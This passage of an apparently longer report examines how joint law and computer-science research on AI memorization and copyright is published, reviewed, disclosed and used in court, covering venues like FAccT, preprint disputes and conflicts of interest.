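| Survey of open problems | 33 | July 2024 | April 2025, in a machine learning journal |
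| Paper on machine unlearning | 37 | December 2024 | 2025, in a conference's position-paper track |
| *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* | 3 | 2023 | 2024 (16-page conference version) and 2025 (law journal) |
| Study of memorized books | 9 | By June 2025 | October 2026, at a conference |

Four examples are too few to establish a typical delay, but they show that a conference's three-month review is only part of the wait. Researchers also spend time revising a paper and may have to submit it more than once.

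### Venues made for joint work

FAccT, the largest of these venues, accepted 24.1% of submissions in 2024 and 26.8% in 2025, according to FAccT (2025). In 2026 it accepted 325 of 985 submissions, or 33%. That year the organizers began letting researchers revise and resubmit promising papers that needed more work, and 216 of the accepted papers came through this route.

Only 30 of the accepted papers were mainly about law and policy, compared with 115 about evaluation. The organizers don't report how many law papers they received, so the number could be low because lawyers rarely submit or because reviewers rarely accept their work.

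Lawyers can present a paper at FAccT as non-archival and still publish it in a law review. FAccT's *Non-Archival Papers* explains that the proceedings then contain only the title, authors and abstract. A computer scientist on the same paper therefore gives up the full conference publication that would count toward tenure.

The ACM Symposium on Computer Science and Law, which began in 2019, requires papers to combine rigorous reasoning from both fields, according to *SoK: Scope and Mission of CS&Law* (Feigenbaum and Weitzner, 2025). A paper doesn't need enough new computer science or new law to interest a specialist venue, because working out how the two fit together can be the contribution.

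For example, under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, anonymous data must not allow anyone to single out a person. An EU advisory body had said that k-anonymity, a technique that makes each record look the same as several others, prevents this. Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim defined "singling out" mathematically and proved that k-anonymity can fail to prevent it. The proof required mathematical training, but a mathematician without legal knowledge might not have known that the phrase needed a definition.

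Feigenbaum and Weitzner also advise tenure committees that senior members of the community can write letters assessing a candidate, and that many candidates will have published in a leading venue of at least one field as well as at the symposium. A young researcher may therefore still have to meet a traditional department's standards in addition to doing the joint work.

Some machine learning conferences have a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a new method or experiment. The unlearning paper appeared in that track at NeurIPS, a leading conference, so the computer scientists who worked on it got a publication their departments would recognize. It probably helps the lawyers less, because their colleagues may never have heard of the track.

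Workshops are quicker and easier to get into, and researchers can usually publish the same work elsewhere afterward. That makes them good places to find partners and get comments, but they count for little in a tenure case. Technical AI governance workshops also carry little weight, which is a drawback because, as Soder and Wei note, the field has no dedicated venue.

### Preprints and errors in court

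Preprints let courts and officials see evidence early. A judge who insisted on peer review could not have used the book study in June 2025. But a preprint can reach a court before anyone outside the team has checked it.

The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the study that used five-word matches, shows how hard such checking can be. Its lead author sent Cooper a draft before the paper's release in March 2026. Cooper replied with the objections that seemed most serious, including the missing information about cost. Cooper felt the exchange went badly and kept the remaining objections private, partly because the lead author was a student. The full criticism came out only in September, after plaintiffs had started asking about the paper.

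Private criticism lets authors fix a paper without embarrassment, but it doesn't help a lawyer who finds the uncorrected version. About six months passed before the public could read Cooper's objections. The objections were Cooper's own, made outside any journal's review process. Cooper had asked two senior colleagues to check the reasoning, but wasn't a neutral referee because Cooper had developed competing measures of memorization.

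US federal courts don't require scientific evidence to be peer-reviewed. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, judges may consider peer review along with whether experts have tested a method, how often it makes mistakes and whether other specialists accept it. For a memorization study, the error rate is the most useful of these factors. A judge could ask what coverage the method gives for a book that wasn't in the model's training data, and be wary if the expert doesn't know.

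Legal footnotes label preprints as unpublished manuscripts, which helps a little, but the label is unreliable. Lemley and Cooper use it for a paper on memorization by Vitaly Feldman that a major computer science conference published in 2020. Readers would have to look up each paper to find out whether it had passed review.

Researchers also get little credit for checking other people's work. Cooper described writing the criticism as time-consuming and unpleasant, and has decided not to start new work on the subject for now. Courts may lose other good critics for the same reasons unless universities or journals start to reward published corrections.

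### Company ties

Companies have much of the money, computing power and expertise that this research needs. Feigenbaum and Weitzner expect US federal funding to shrink and suggest the technology industry as another source. They disclose in their paper that Feigenbaum also works with Amazon.

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI funded the book study, but at least four of the nine authors had company ties. Cooper worked at Microsoft until December 2025. Percy Liang co-founded the AI company Together AI, and Christopher De Sa consults for it. In an article with Cooper, Lemley lists Meta in *Kadrey* and Anthropic in *Bartz* among his past clients and says he had none as of July 2026.

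These ties are a good reason to look closely at the study's argument against class actions, although its findings about Meta's model also help some plaintiffs. Disclosure matters more for the legal conclusions than for the published measurements, which anyone can check.

Cooper thinks researchers should at least disclose their funding and conflicts of interest, because a growing share of work on AI and copyright comes from people with a stake in lawsuits. Conference rules can hide these conflicts from reviewers. In its author guide, FAccT tells researchers to leave the statement of competing interests out of their submissions because it could identify them. FAccT could instead ask for an anonymous version, such as "one author has represented a defendant in a case discussed here".

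### Separate standards or shared ones

Each field has good reason to keep its own standards. Few people can judge both a statistical control and a reading of the Copyright Act, so a venue that applies both fields' standards may have to rely on reviewers who can judge only half of the paper. FAccT already had trouble finding enough reviewers in 2026, when it had 640 for 933 papers, and its organizers admit that some reviews lacked detail. A legal argument may also need 40 pages, which no conference would print, and experimental results lose value if an editor takes a year to publish them.

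Separate standards also protect against work that is weak in both fields. A computer scientist may accept a poor legal argument because it looks sophisticated, and a lawyer may accept a poor experiment for the same reason. Publishing the experiment and the legal argument separately exposes each to people who can find its flaws.

The case for merging is strongest when the mistake is in how the two fields' work is connected. Examples are the problem with k-anonymity and the use of a five-word match to show that a model could replace a book in the market. Separate reviewers could approve the mathematics and the law without noticing that one doesn't support the other. Fewer people will do such work if it counts only as an extra.

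The fields could keep their own tests of quality but adopt common rules for reporting contributions and funding and for correcting mistakes, because these rules don't depend on whether a paper contains proofs or case law. For joint papers, an editor could appoint one reviewer from each field and ask both to judge, in addition to their usual review, whether the evidence supports the legal conclusion.
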